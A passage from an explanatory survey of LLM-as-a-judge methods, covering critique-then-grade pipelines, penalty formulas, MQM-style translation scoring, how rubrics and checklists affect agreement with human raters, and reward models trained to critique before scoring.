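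Requiring critics to agree also can't remove an error they share. Mahmud drew five answers per design from each of three models. All five were identical for 93% to 94% of designs, and taking the majority did not improve accuracy. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that the OpenSSL encryption library had a security hole. A single practical test showed that the hole did not exist. MagicSchool's panels probably did better because many of its flags were borderline and changed from run to run.

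A unanimity rule can also make rejection easier. Kong and colleagues' final verifier accepts a proof only if all eight of its passes accept it, so one objection is enough to reject. This raised the share of invalid proofs it caught from 77% to 85% and lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. The rule suits proofs because all 11 models in the main test were better at accepting valid proofs than at rejecting invalid ones. When critics already miss too many errors, a filter that removes objections would make the grades worse.

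A separate checker can be the most expensive remedy. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer at Meta in which one model lists problems, another scores each from 0 to 10, and hand-written rules help remove the weak ones. The team tested it with Meta's own fine-tuned Llama models and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both roles.

| Models | Precision before filtering | Precision after | Recall before filtering | Recall after |
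|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 78.2% | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.4% | 51.6% | 30.6% | 11.5% |

The filter discarded about seven-eighths of the real problems the Llama model found and almost two-thirds of those Claude found. Meta accepted this because its programmers cared more about avoiding false alarms than about catching everything. A grader that received only 1.2% of the real problems would have almost no evidence on which to base its grade.

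The precision figures are probably too low, because the reference list contained only problems that one of three models had found and two engineers had accepted. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) shows that an incomplete reference can mislead. Reviewers examined 25 answers that a judge had flagged even though the answers avoided the error planted in the source. They found no definite false alarms, and 22 of the answers contained some other genuine error. The loss of recall at Meta is harder to dismiss, because the filter removed problems that engineers had already confirmed.

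A pipeline can reduce this loss by keeping the problems it can't confirm. When MagicSchool's panels disagree, the software records the case at a lower priority instead of deleting it. A filter could drop only the complaints that the text or the rubric contradicts, and pass the doubtful ones to the grader marked as unconfirmed.

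## Turning a list of problems into a grade

Once the critic has listed the problems, and any filter has removed the false ones, software can calculate a grade from the list, or the grader can read the list and decide. The simplest calculation counts the problems, so that *n* problems give a penalty of

*P* = *n*.

A weighted sum charges more for serious problems. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of problem *i*,

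*P* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ.

A capped penalty is the same sum with a limit *c*, beyond which further problems cost nothing:

*P* = min(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ, *c*).

With a checklist, the grader answers a set of yes-or-no questions, and the score is the weighted share that the text passes. If *v*ⱼ is the weight of item *j*, and *x*ⱼ is 1 when the text passes it and 0 when it fails,

*S* = (*v*₁*x*₁ + … + *v*ₘ*x*ₘ) / (*v*₁ + … + *v*ₘ).

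An overall judgement has no formula, because the grader simply picks a score after reading the critique.

In the free-bus example, the critic reported three major problems and two minor ones, but only one of the major problems was real. With weights of 5 for major and 1 for minor, the critic's full list gives a penalty of 3 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 17, and the checked list gives 5 + 2 = 7. For the checklist, suppose two items worth 5 each cover the accuracy of the main event and the figures, and two items worth 1 each cover spelling and repetition.

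| Rule | Full list | Checked list |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 5 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | 17 | 7 |
| Capped penalty (0.05 minor, 0.15 major, limit 0.15) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Checklist, share passed | 0% | 42% |

The complaint about the bus company's history adds 5 to the weighted sum but doesn't affect the checklist, because no item asks about background. However, a fixed checklist misses any fault that nobody anticipated, and it treats one wrong figure and three wrong figures as the same failure. The items can also come from the critique. The grader then marks each reported problem as confirmed or not, and the score is a weighted sum of the confirmed problems.

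Any set of weights fixes how many small faults equal a large one. A summary with seven spelling mistakes and no other fault would also get a penalty of 7, although most readers would probably mind a false report of a council vote more. A long essay also gets a larger total penalty than a short one with the same error rate, unless the software divides the total by the number of words.

The penalty still has to be converted into a grade. Subtracting it from 10 would give the bus summary 3 out of 10 with the checked list and a negative grade with the full one. The conversion doesn't affect how the texts rank, but it does affect whether the grades match human ones, so a developer would need some human-graded texts to choose it.

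### Scoring translations by their errors

Translation researchers already score texts this way. In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework, professional annotators mark each error in a translation and label its type and severity. A formula then computes the score from these labels, with a penalty of roughly 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one. Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Devil is in the Errors* that raters who only have to supply a number can give rushed and noisy scores.

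A newer method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), ends with an overall judgement. Annotators mark the errors and their severity, then set a slider between 0 ("broken") and 100 ("perfect"). The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a contest for automatic judges of translation. In 2025, the contest took its human scores from ESA for 14 language pairs and from MQM for two (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

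*GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) used GPT-4 in place of a human annotator. The prompt contained three worked examples and asked for a list of errors, each labelled critical, major or minor. These labels carried weights of 25, 5 and 1. In the 2023 contest, GEMBA-MQM ordered 96.5% of pairs of translation systems the same way human annotators did, the best result of any entry. BLEU, the word-overlap formula, scored 85.9%. On a broader measure that also covered single passages, GEMBA-MQM scored 0.802, below XCOMET-Ensemble, which was trained on human ratings and scored 0.825.

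One error category produced many false alarms. An early version of the prompt asked for breaches of "locale convention", such as the wrong date format, and with GPT-3.5 these made up 32% of all reported errors. The model once flagged the word "euros" in a correct translation from Czech, perhaps because the Czech Republic doesn't use the euro. Removing the category raised ranking accuracy on Czech and German from 81.3% to 83.0%, but lowered it on a public test set from 89.8% to 86.5%. Removing the false alarms may have helped so little because those that fall equally on every system cancel out in a ranking, though they would still affect the grade of a single text.

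Fernandes and colleagues compared two ways of scoring translations with Google's PaLM-2 models. Their method, AutoMQM, asked for a list of errors and computed the score by summing the penalties. The other asked for a score from 0 to 100. The table gives the Pearson correlation with human scores on single passages. This measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Bison is the smaller model, and some runs included a human reference translation.

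| Model | English–German: chosen score | English–German: summed errors | Chinese–English: chosen score | Chinese–English: summed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bison, with reference | 0.394 | 0.369 | 0.322 | 0.355 |
| Bison, no reference | 0.355 | 0.297 | 0.299 | 0.331 |
| Unicorn, with reference | 0.401 | 0.432 | 0.349 | 0.442 |
| Unicorn, no reference | 0.275 | 0.368 | 0.252 | 0.429 |

Summing the errors helped the larger model every time, by between 0.03 and 0.18. It helped the smaller model on Chinese but hurt it on German. The comparison somewhat favors AutoMQM, which used the best of many sets of worked examples, while the other prompt had none. But worked examples almost never improved the scores the models assigned directly.

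Part of the gain may have come from not asking the models for a score directly. When asked for a score from 0 to 100, they nearly always gave one of a few values, such as 0, 50, 90 or 95. One model had never given a 79, but when it was shown a single worked example with that score, 79 began to dominate its answers. The summed penalties took many more values, and their distribution was much closer to that of human scores.

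The error lists were imprecise. The models flagged more than half of the words in major errors, but they also flagged too many words overall. The errors Unicorn marked were about five words long on average, compared with two for those the annotators marked. The extra words did not affect the score, because AutoMQM deducts points for each error regardless of its length.

### Where computed scores stand now

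*GEMBA V2* (Junczys-Dowmunt, 2025), a successor, uses GPT-4.1 mini to score every passage ten times, then discards outliers and takes a weighted average of the rest. It had the highest average correlation on the MQM test sets from the 2024 contest.

In the 2025 contest, the organisers also had 12 general-purpose models score the translations using one ESA-like prompt. In the next table, "systems" measures agreement with people on which translation system is better, with credit for matching how certain the human result is. "Passages" measures accuracy in comparing translations of the same passage, including ties. chrF is a formula that counts the character sequences a translation shares with a human reference, so it can't score the two language pairs without references.

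| Judge | Systems, 14 pairs with references | Passages | Systems, 2 pairs without references | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA V2 | 0.811 | 0.533 | 0.764 | 0.512 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.725 | 0.496 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 | 0.729 | 0.419 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | – | – |

GEMBA V2 did better than GPT-4.1 on passages, which are the closer match to grading a single text. It did so with a smaller version of the same model, though averaging over ten runs may account for some of its lead. Neither matched chrF on passages, a surprising result that Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain. The texts that year were longer and harder than before, and covered more languages.

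Adding up errors may also work badly for one type of failure seen in the contest. Some systems translated English into Serbian in the Latin script when the task required Cyrillic, which made the whole translation wrong. A judge might list this as one error or as fifty, and neither total would clearly mark the translation as unusable. Lavie and colleagues measured how well each judge identified translations that people had scored below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second human annotator achieved an F1 score of 86%, GPT-4.1 74% and GEMBA V2 29%. Differences between the underlying models may also have contributed to the gap, although an entry built on OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, working without references, scored 23%.

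Finding individual errors remains hard. Every entry in the 2025 error-detection task used a language model, but Lavie and colleagues report that the entries fell far short of human performance in locating errors and judging their severity. A computed score can therefore rank systems well even when many of the listed errors are wrong. The findings of the 2026 contest, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators", which suggests that good results no longer depend on large proprietary models.

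### Limiting the penalty

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, used a capped penalty to select training examples. Three copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. A fourth copy acted as the critic and listed flaws. A minor flaw, such as a redundant phrase, cost *p* = 0.05. A moderate one, such as weak evidence, cost 0.10, and a severe one, such as a factual error, cost 0.15. The software then subtracted

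δ = min(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ, 0.15)

from all three scores. It kept an answer as a good example if every adjusted score was at least 7, and as a bad example if none was above 4, provided that the three scores were not too far apart.

One severe flaw is enough to reach the maximum deduction. In the bus example, the false report of the vote alone brings the full deduction of 0.15, so the two false alarms don't increase it, but two more real errors wouldn't have increased it either. Yao and colleagues set a low limit because they wanted the critic to settle close decisions without outweighing the three scores.

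They tested different limits by training Mistral-7B on the selected answers and having GPT-4o score the trained model on MT-Bench from 1 to 10.

| Limit on the penalty | MT-Bench score after training |
|---|---|
| 0 (no critic) | 7.24 |
| 0.05 | 7.37 |
| 0.10 | 7.46 |
| 0.15 | 7.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.48 |

Mistral-7B scored 7.41 before this training, so selecting answers without the critic, or with a limit of 0.05, lowered its score, while limits of 0.10 and above raised it slightly. The full method lowered the score of a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 7.85 to 7.80. These scores measure the quality of the trained model, so they don't show whether the penalties brought any grade closer to a human one.

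It is also unclear why the size of the limit would matter. The scores in Yao and colleagues' worked examples are all whole numbers. If all their other scores were too, any penalty from 0.05 to 0.20 would push a 7 below the threshold and leave an 8 above it, so every limit except zero would select the same answers. In one printed example, the average score also falls by 0.45, three times the stated maximum.

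For grading, a limit is more useful if it is higher than the penalty that most flawed texts deserve. With weights of 5 and 1 and a limit of 10, the full bus list would get a penalty of 10 and the checked list a penalty of 7. The limit would remove most of the extra penalty from the false alarms and still leave room to count a few more real errors.

### Reasons before the score

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The critique can therefore influence the score only if it comes first. If the score comes first, the model may simply generate reasons that justify it.

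*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) measured the effect of having a judge of code quality give its reasons before its score. The judge rated 54 code directories from 1 to 5. Putting the reasons first, with the rubric unchanged, raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9% and cut the average error from 0.72 to 0.57 points. Four earlier attempts to improve the judge by rewording its instructions had achieved almost nothing. Two of them capped the score of any code with a particular serious defect, which increased the number of exact matches by one directory in one case and reduced it by one in the other.

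The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. The improvement is five more directories out of 54, or three more compared with the judge's original prompt. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories. A model tuned to match the engineers scored the other 39, so Wahi mostly measured agreement with another model.

Mahmud's tests on circuit designs found a similar effect, but Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning first often made judges worse. Putting the critique first lets it influence the score, which can make the score more or less accurate. Whether the critique or the score comes first probably matters less for newer models that reason at length before they print anything.

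### One call or two

The gain Wahi measured doesn't require a second call to the model, because the judge wrote its reasons and its score in a single reply. A weighted sum doesn't require one either, because software can compute it from the critic's list. *GEMBA-MQM* allows a rough comparison between Kocmi and Federmann's single-step prompt and EAPrompt, an earlier method that also lists translation errors but has the model reason through a chain of steps. With GPT-3.5 and no reference translations, the single-step prompt ranked 89.8% of system pairs correctly and EAPrompt ranked 89.4%. The prompts differed in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that extra steps add little.

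A second call has other advantages. Software can remove false alarms before the critique reaches the grader, the critic can be prompted to be hostile and the grader to be neutral, and the two can be different models. The grader also has no critique of its own to stay consistent with. The drawback is that the pipeline must process the text twice.

A researcher could measure what the second call adds by having a model write a critique and a score in one reply, then giving that critique to a fresh copy of the model and asking for another score. Since the critique would be identical, any difference in agreement with people would come from the separate call. Neither Wahi nor Kocmi and Federmann ran this test.

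Extra calls can also divide the critic's work. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, prompt GPT-4.1 mini three times. The first call checks the meaning against the source. The second checks the language without seeing the source, which might lead it to report errors of meaning. The third reads the whole document for names and terms that are translated inconsistently. Software merges the three lists, adds up the severities of the errors, each rated from 1 to 4, and makes the total negative, so errors of severity 2, 1 and 3 give a score of −6. The third call changed 10% of the scores but not the ranking of the translation systems. They submitted the system before the human ratings came out, so they could not say whether the changes were improvements.

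### Merits that a list of faults leaves out

If a score is computed only from faults, every faultless text gets the maximum. Suppose a second summary of the bus article reads: "A city ran free weekend buses for six months. Councillors will vote in September on whether to continue." If the rubric doesn't require any figures, this summary loses no points. A third summary also reports the cost, the rise in passengers and the transport chief's reaction, but misspells her name and loses 1 point. Many readers would prefer the third summary, but the weighted sum ranks it lower.

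FACET's results may include an example of this. It gave machine translations that people had corrected an average rank of 1.3, ahead of every other entry, and translations that people had written from scratch an average rank of 13.3. In the two language pairs that had both kinds, they came 1st and 15th respectively. Kim, Park and Kim suggest that the corrected translations may simply have been more polished, or that the judge may have penalised the freer choices of people translating from scratch. When a score counts only faults, a freer choice can lower the score but can't raise it, even if it works well.

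This limitation matters less in translation than in most writing, because the source text determines what a good translation should contain. An essay can earn a high grade for an original argument or a well-chosen example, but a critic can't quote the absence of either as an error. The good results of MQM-style scoring therefore probably carry over better to factual summaries than to essays.

One way to credit a text's merits is to add each merit to the checklist, so that a text loses points for lacking it. Another is to score the merits separately and use the critic only for deductions, as Yao and colleagues did. The third is to have the grader make an overall judgement, weighing the critique against everything else in the text.

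An overall judgement can give merits too much weight, though. In one of Wahi's cases, a program reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, so it would eventually crash under heavy use. The judge praised its conventional naming and gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while the human expert gave it 1. In another, a library contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and the judge cited the error handling as a merit because it was defensive. A critic that reported these faults as severe would give the grader a reason to lower the score. Software can enforce a lower score by capping the grade of any text with a confirmed severe fault. Unlike Wahi's rules, which were in the prompt, the cap doesn't depend on the judge following it, but it would also lower the grade when a false alarm passes the check.

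## How much the grade depends on the rubric

Even when a critique is accurate, the grade depends on which problems the rubric counts and how heavily it weights them. Take the short summary of the bus article: "A city ran free weekend buses for six months. Councillors will vote in September on whether to continue." A critic might correctly report that it leaves out the £400,000 cost, the 12% rise in passengers and the transport chief's reaction.

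Suppose that a factual accuracy rubric fails any summary that contradicts the article, and that a completeness rubric requires the summary to state the trial's length, its cost, its effect on passenger numbers and the status of the council's decision.

| Problem reported | Accuracy rubric | Completeness rubric |
|---|---|---|
| The cost is missing | Doesn't count | Required point missing |
| The rise in passengers is missing | Doesn't count | Required point missing |
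| The transport chief's reaction is missing | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

The earlier summary, which wrongly reported that the council had voted, could get the opposite verdicts because it contradicts the article but mentions all four required points. The two rubrics therefore rank the summaries in opposite orders, and a more accurate critic would not change that.

Judges that write their own rubrics can disagree in the same way. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes a creative-writing task for which a model produced a detailed outline instead of a story. GPT-5.1 flagged that the writing was still at the planning stage and gave it 7.1 out of 10. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged the same fault and gave it 3.0, because its rubric capped outlines at 5 or 6.

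The rubric also affects how closely judges match people. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the same five judges and three people scored the same answers to questions about culture. The correlation between judges and people was 88% as high as the correlation between one person and another on task quality, but only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective rubrics. A figure for human agreement is therefore specific to the rubric as well as the judge.

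### Comparing scores from different checklists

When the checklist comes from the critique, each text is graded against a different checklist, so texts with equal scores may differ in quality. Suppose two summaries both leave out the cost of the trial. The first has no other faults, so the critic reports the missing cost as a major problem. The second also misreports the vote, and the critic reports that error but overlooks the missing cost. Each summary has one confirmed major problem and gets the same score, although the second is worse.

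A checklist fixed for each question avoids this. Both summaries would lose points for the missing cost, and only one would lose points for the vote. But a fixed checklist misses unforeseen faults, and it doesn't make scores comparable across questions, because passing 80% of the items may be easy on one question and hard on another.

One compromise is to collect critiques of several answers to the same question, merge the confirmed problems into one checklist, and grade every answer against the full checklist. This uses the problems the critic found and holds every answer to the same standard. But the pipeline has to grade the answers as a batch, and if a later answer has a new kind of problem, it has to grade the earlier ones again.

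*Open Rubric System* (2026) compares answers in pairs instead of giving them absolute scores. It writes a rubric for each pair based on the differences between the two answers, then compares them one criterion at a time. Because the criteria differ between pairs, answer A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A. The system derives all its rubrics from one fixed set of principles, which may make such contradictions less common.

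### SAGE: one rubric for every pair

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a benchmark that measures contradictions of this kind. It has 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, a judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts. In the hard version, one model wrote all six answers, so they are similar in quality.

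The benchmark measures inconsistency in two ways. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs on which the judge's preference changes when the two answers swap places. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those verdicts must change.

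Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of 13 models on the hard version, but it still had an instability of 0.25, and an average of 4.08 verdicts per question would have had to change. The two measures largely overlap because every pair with an unstable verdict needs at least one change. Unstable pairs therefore account for at least 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 of the 4.08 changes.

Feng and colleagues suspected that judges use different criteria for different pairs of answers to the same question. To test this, they had the judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair. This reduced instability by 16.1% and order violations by 11.0%, so most of the instability remained.

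The improvement is more certain than the reason for it. If shifting criteria were the main problem, a fixed rubric should make circular preferences less common. But for any judge resembling the 13 in the main test, the drop in unstable pairs would be enough to produce the whole fall in order violations. The rubric may have steadied verdicts on single pairs more than it removed circular rankings.

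Twenty graduate-level annotators compared answers to a sample of 50 questions, and they were inconsistent too. On the hard version, their instability was 0.33 and they averaged 6.5 order violations, both worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. However, different people saw the two orders of each pair, so a difference of opinion between them counted as inconsistency, whereas each model was compared only with itself.

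The rubric experiment shows an improvement in consistency, not in agreement with people. Across the 13 models, the more consistent judges did make fewer errors on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.89. But stronger models are probably both more consistent and more accurate, so this doesn't show that making a given judge more consistent also makes it more accurate. (Feng and colleagues also tested debating judges, which were usually less consistent than single ones.)

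### When judges agree with each other

Agreement between different judges is also weak evidence that they are right. Song, Zheng and Xu had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score texts that 32 models had each written for 100 tasks. They repeated this at 11 temperatures (settings for how random a model's output is), for a total of 105,600 evaluations. The judges scored each text from 1 to 10 on the five criteria of a checklist written for that task.

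Song, Zheng and Xu compared how judges ranked whole models by averaging each model's scores over the 100 tasks. The judges' rankings had an average correlation of 0.99. To compare their scores for single texts, they correlated two judges' scores on every criterion for one model's output at a time. This correlation averaged 0.72 over all models, temperatures and pairs of judges.

Part of this gap is expected, because averaging over 100 tasks cancels out many errors. The models' average scores also ranged widely, from 1.2 to 7.8. Texts by a single model usually differ less in quality, which lowers the correlation even if the judges are just as precise. Still, 0.72 is the more relevant figure for grading a single text.

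Song, Zheng and Xu then tested how much of the agreement came from sharing a rubric, using texts by only two of the models. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the average correlation was 0.24. When the judges wrote their own criteria under the same five required headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity), it rose to 0.62. The rise of 0.38 is 62% of the final figure, so they concluded that shared structure accounts for 62% of agreement. Giving the judges an identical rubric instead of only the headings raised the correlation slightly for one model's texts and lowered it slightly for the other's.

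The 62% may be too high, because the starting correlation may be too low. Elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same method of self-written rubrics gives correlations of 0.43 and 0.53 for the two models. Starting from their average, the rise to 0.62 would be only about 23% of the final figure. Judges should also be expected to agree more when they share a rubric, since one purpose of a rubric is to make them score the same qualities.

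Song, Zheng and Xu also argue that judges write detailed critiques but base their scores on surface features such as formatting, fluency and a confident tone. In their main example, a model wrote an investment pitch for a tutoring company in China, where the government had banned such businesses in 2021. Gemini gave the pitch 9.9 and Claude 9.3, praising its formatting and professional tone. Song, Zheng and Xu then had the judges recall facts about the subject and write a new rubric before scoring. Claude cited the ban and lowered its score to 6.5, and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9.

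This example shows that a polished critique can miss a fatal problem. The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that the judges' earlier agreement was superficial. Song, Zheng and Xu take the fall in agreement when judges had to recall relevant knowledge as a sign of this, but the judges also began writing their own rubrics at that point, which could have lowered agreement by itself. Some may also have used different scales. GPT-5.1 described one patent document as slightly above average and gave it 3.2, which makes more sense out of 5 than out of 10. The study had no human ratings, so it can't show which scores were better.

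### Clearer wording, same distance from people

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, did have human ratings. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged SummEval summaries, Topical-Chat replies and answers from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Han and Kim split each rubric into clauses and found the clauses the judges disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses to make them clearer, sometimes adding examples.

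On SummEval, the judges' agreement with each other rose from an alpha of 0.58 to 0.65, but their agreement with the human experts did not improve (Kendall's tau changed by −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance.

They also had the model rewrite an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest. This barely improved agreement among the judges on SummEval, yet their combined scores ended up slightly closer to the experts' than after the targeted rewriting (a tau of 0.516 against 0.494), though that difference could be due to chance. Either way, the targeted rewriting made the judges' interpretations more alike without bringing them closer to the experts'. The procedure could not have been deliberately steering them towards the experts, because it never used human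 ratings to choose or rewrite a clause.

### Rubrics that bring judges closer to people

Early results suggested that detailed instructions hardly mattered. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on eight datasets with increasingly detailed prompts. The least detailed prompt contained only an instruction to rate quality. The next named a criterion, such as coherence, and the most detailed also defined it and described each score. The table gives the Pearson correlation with human ratings.

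| Judge | Quality only | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |

GPT-4 Turbo got nearly all the benefit from the name of the criterion alone, probably because its default standard for coherence or fluency was already close to the raters'. The full rubric helped the smallest Llama model more, but it made Phi-3 worse.

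Criteria written for a specific task matter more, because a judge can't infer them from a name. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) used BiGGen-Bench, which has handwritten criteria for its tasks and a reference answer for each question. Removing the criteria lowered GPT-4o's correlation with human scores from 0.67 to 0.59. Removing the reference answer as well lowered it to 0.49.

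GPT-4o was equally consistent with and without the criteria, with an alpha of 0.91 over five runs in both cases. A developer who checked only whether the judge repeated its scores would therefore have missed the first drop.

A reference answer can largely replace a rubric when a question has a right answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six inexpensive judges grade answers to questions from Taiwanese national exams. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed the marking criteria but left the official answer, and the judges agreed as well as before (0.89 compared with 0.88, where 1 means identical scores). When Lin removed the official answer too, agreement fell to 0.63 and the judges gave higher marks. Lin had no human graders, so these figures measure only agreement among the judges. The exam boards publish no official answers for essays and translations, so judges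 have to rely more on the criteria for those questions.

Rubrics leave out some of what human raters know. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that judges came closest to human raters when a score's description referred to something visible in the text. They did worse when the description's meaning seemed to depend on outside knowledge. For instance, raters may have scored English learners' essays by comparing them with other learners' writing, while the judges took the descriptions literally. The study can't rule out other causes, such as a tendency to avoid top scores.

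These results suggest that a rubric improves a judge's agreement with human raters when it gives the judge information that the raters had and it lacked, such as the criteria for a particular task, a correct answer, or the standard a learner's essay should meet. Headings, clearer wording or a rubric that the judge writes itself can make verdicts more uniform without adding that information. For a critique-then-grade pipeline, asking human graders why they disagree with the judge would therefore be more useful than having the judge clarify its own rubric.

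### The direction of the scale

Yamauchi and colleagues also found that describing only the highest and lowest scores worked as well as describing all five. But the numbers themselves can affect a judge. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges give the same assessment when the descriptions stay the same but the numbers are reversed, so that 1 means excellent and 5 means poor. A reversed score *s* then corresponds to 6 − *s* on the normal scale.

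Judges don't always repeat their own scores, so the test compares how often a judge gives the same score in two normal runs with how often its normal score matches its reversed-scale score, converted back. On SummEval, Gemma 4 31B repeated 97.7% of its scores, but only 80.8% matched after the reversal. GPT-5.4 repeated 86.2% and matched 81.9%, so the direction of the scale affected it much less. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the reversal lowered agreement by more than two percentage points in 30 of 35 cases.

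The reversal often had the least effect on criteria that a judge can check against a source. For every judge except GPT-5.4, six of the seven, it changed scores for consistency with the article less than scores for coherence or relevance. But safety was among the most affected criteria on BiGGen-Bench, even though its rules are fairly explicit.

Averaging the normal score and the converted reversed score brought judges closer to human ratings of single texts in 13 of 14 cases, though the correlation never rose by more than 0.04. Averaging alone may explain part of the gain, since Yamauchi and colleagues raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.64 to 0.67 by averaging five ordinary scores instead of using one. The method requires grading each text twice, but in a critique-then-grade pipeline the critic would run only once, because the same critique works for both directions.

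*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a simple predictor given only the rubric, and not the answer, did better than chance at predicting judges' verdicts. This could happen even if the judges took the answers into account, because some requirements are harder to meet than others.

### Do checklists help?

With a checklist, the judge doesn't use a numbered scale until the last step. In TICK (Cook and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes a checklist for each task. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) write in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* that Cook and colleagues showed these checklists improved the correlation with human judgement, but that nobody had tested when a judge needs one.

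Furuhashi and colleagues had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways, including with TICK's prompt, and tested them on eight judges. The judges chose which answer was better in each of 885 pairs from an extended version of LLMBar, and scored 250 answers from InFoBench from 1 to 5. Each judge evaluated every item ten times without a checklist. In the selective version, the judge used a checklist only for items where those ten results varied too much.

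Selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type for pairs, and in none of the 48 for scores. Six of the eight judges did worst on pairs when they had no checklist, but no single way of writing the checklists was best for every judge. Scores on InFoBench may have had little room to improve, because the human experts' own ratings had correlations of only 0.35 on the easier questions and 0.52 on the harder ones.

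Furuhashi and colleagues then removed items one at a time from checklists that had moved a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, further from the human scores. About 40% of the items had contributed to the problem, although most had only a small effect. The researchers reviewed a sample of these harmful items and considered more than 85% usable, and 77% of those matched items that people had written for the same tasks. A checklist of sensible requirements can therefore still give them more weight than human raters do.

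Another approach is to learn the missing criteria from human judgements. *Auto-Prompt Ensemble for LLM Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's choices with human labels on 500 pairs of answers and found 92 disagreements. For each disagreement, GPT-4o suggested a criterion that it might have overlooked, and the software kept the criterion only if it corrected the verdict. After further filtering, 16 criteria remained.

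When the system judges a new pair, GPT-4o first chooses an answer as usual, and then each criterion counts as a vote for one of the answers. The votes replace the original choice only if the margin is large enough, which means at least 11 to 5 when there are 16 votes. On six parts of RewardBench where GPT-4o still had room to improve, this raised agreement with the benchmark's labels from 87.2% to 90.5%.

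Without the threshold, the votes always replaced the original choice, and agreement fell to 86.8%, slightly below GPT-4o's result with no extra criteria. The effect varied greatly between datasets.

| Part of RewardBench | GPT-4o alone | Votes always count | Votes count only when lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 71.6% | 87.8% | 85.2% |
| AlpacaEval | 96.6% | 77.2% | 92.8% |
| All six parts | 87.2% | 86.8% | 90.5% |

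The same criteria that corrected many mistakes on LLMBar overturned many correct choices on AlpacaEval. Similarly, if a developer expands the rubric to include every new kind of fault a critic finds, each addition may correct the grade of the text with that fault but make the grades of other texts less accurate.

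## Judges trained to write a critique before they score

Reward models, which score answers during the training of chatbots, are judges that need training themselves. They learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which answer is better. In the standard design, a language model reads the prompt and one answer, and a small extra layer called the reward head produces a score *r* without writing any text. For a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, the chance that the label favours *y*⁺ is modelled as

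σ(*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Training maximizes this chance for the pairs in the data. A lead of 2 points means an 88% chance.

Since 2024, researchers have also trained reward models to write a critique and then use it when scoring. Several of these studies train the same model with and without the critique, a comparison that studies of prompting often lack.

### Critique-out-Loud

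*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) kept the reward head but had the model write a critique before the head produced a score. The data were pairs of answers from a small Llama model. A much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, picked the better answer in each pair and wrote a critique of both.

Training had three steps. The reward model learned to imitate the large model's critiques. It then wrote its own critique of every answer, and these replaced the large model's critiques in the data. Finally, the reward head learned to score each answer with the model's own critique in view. During this last step, the model minimised

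*L* = *L*_reward + λ*L*_critique,

where *L*_reward penalises wrong preferences, *L*_critique keeps the model in practice at writing critiques, and λ sets the balance between them.

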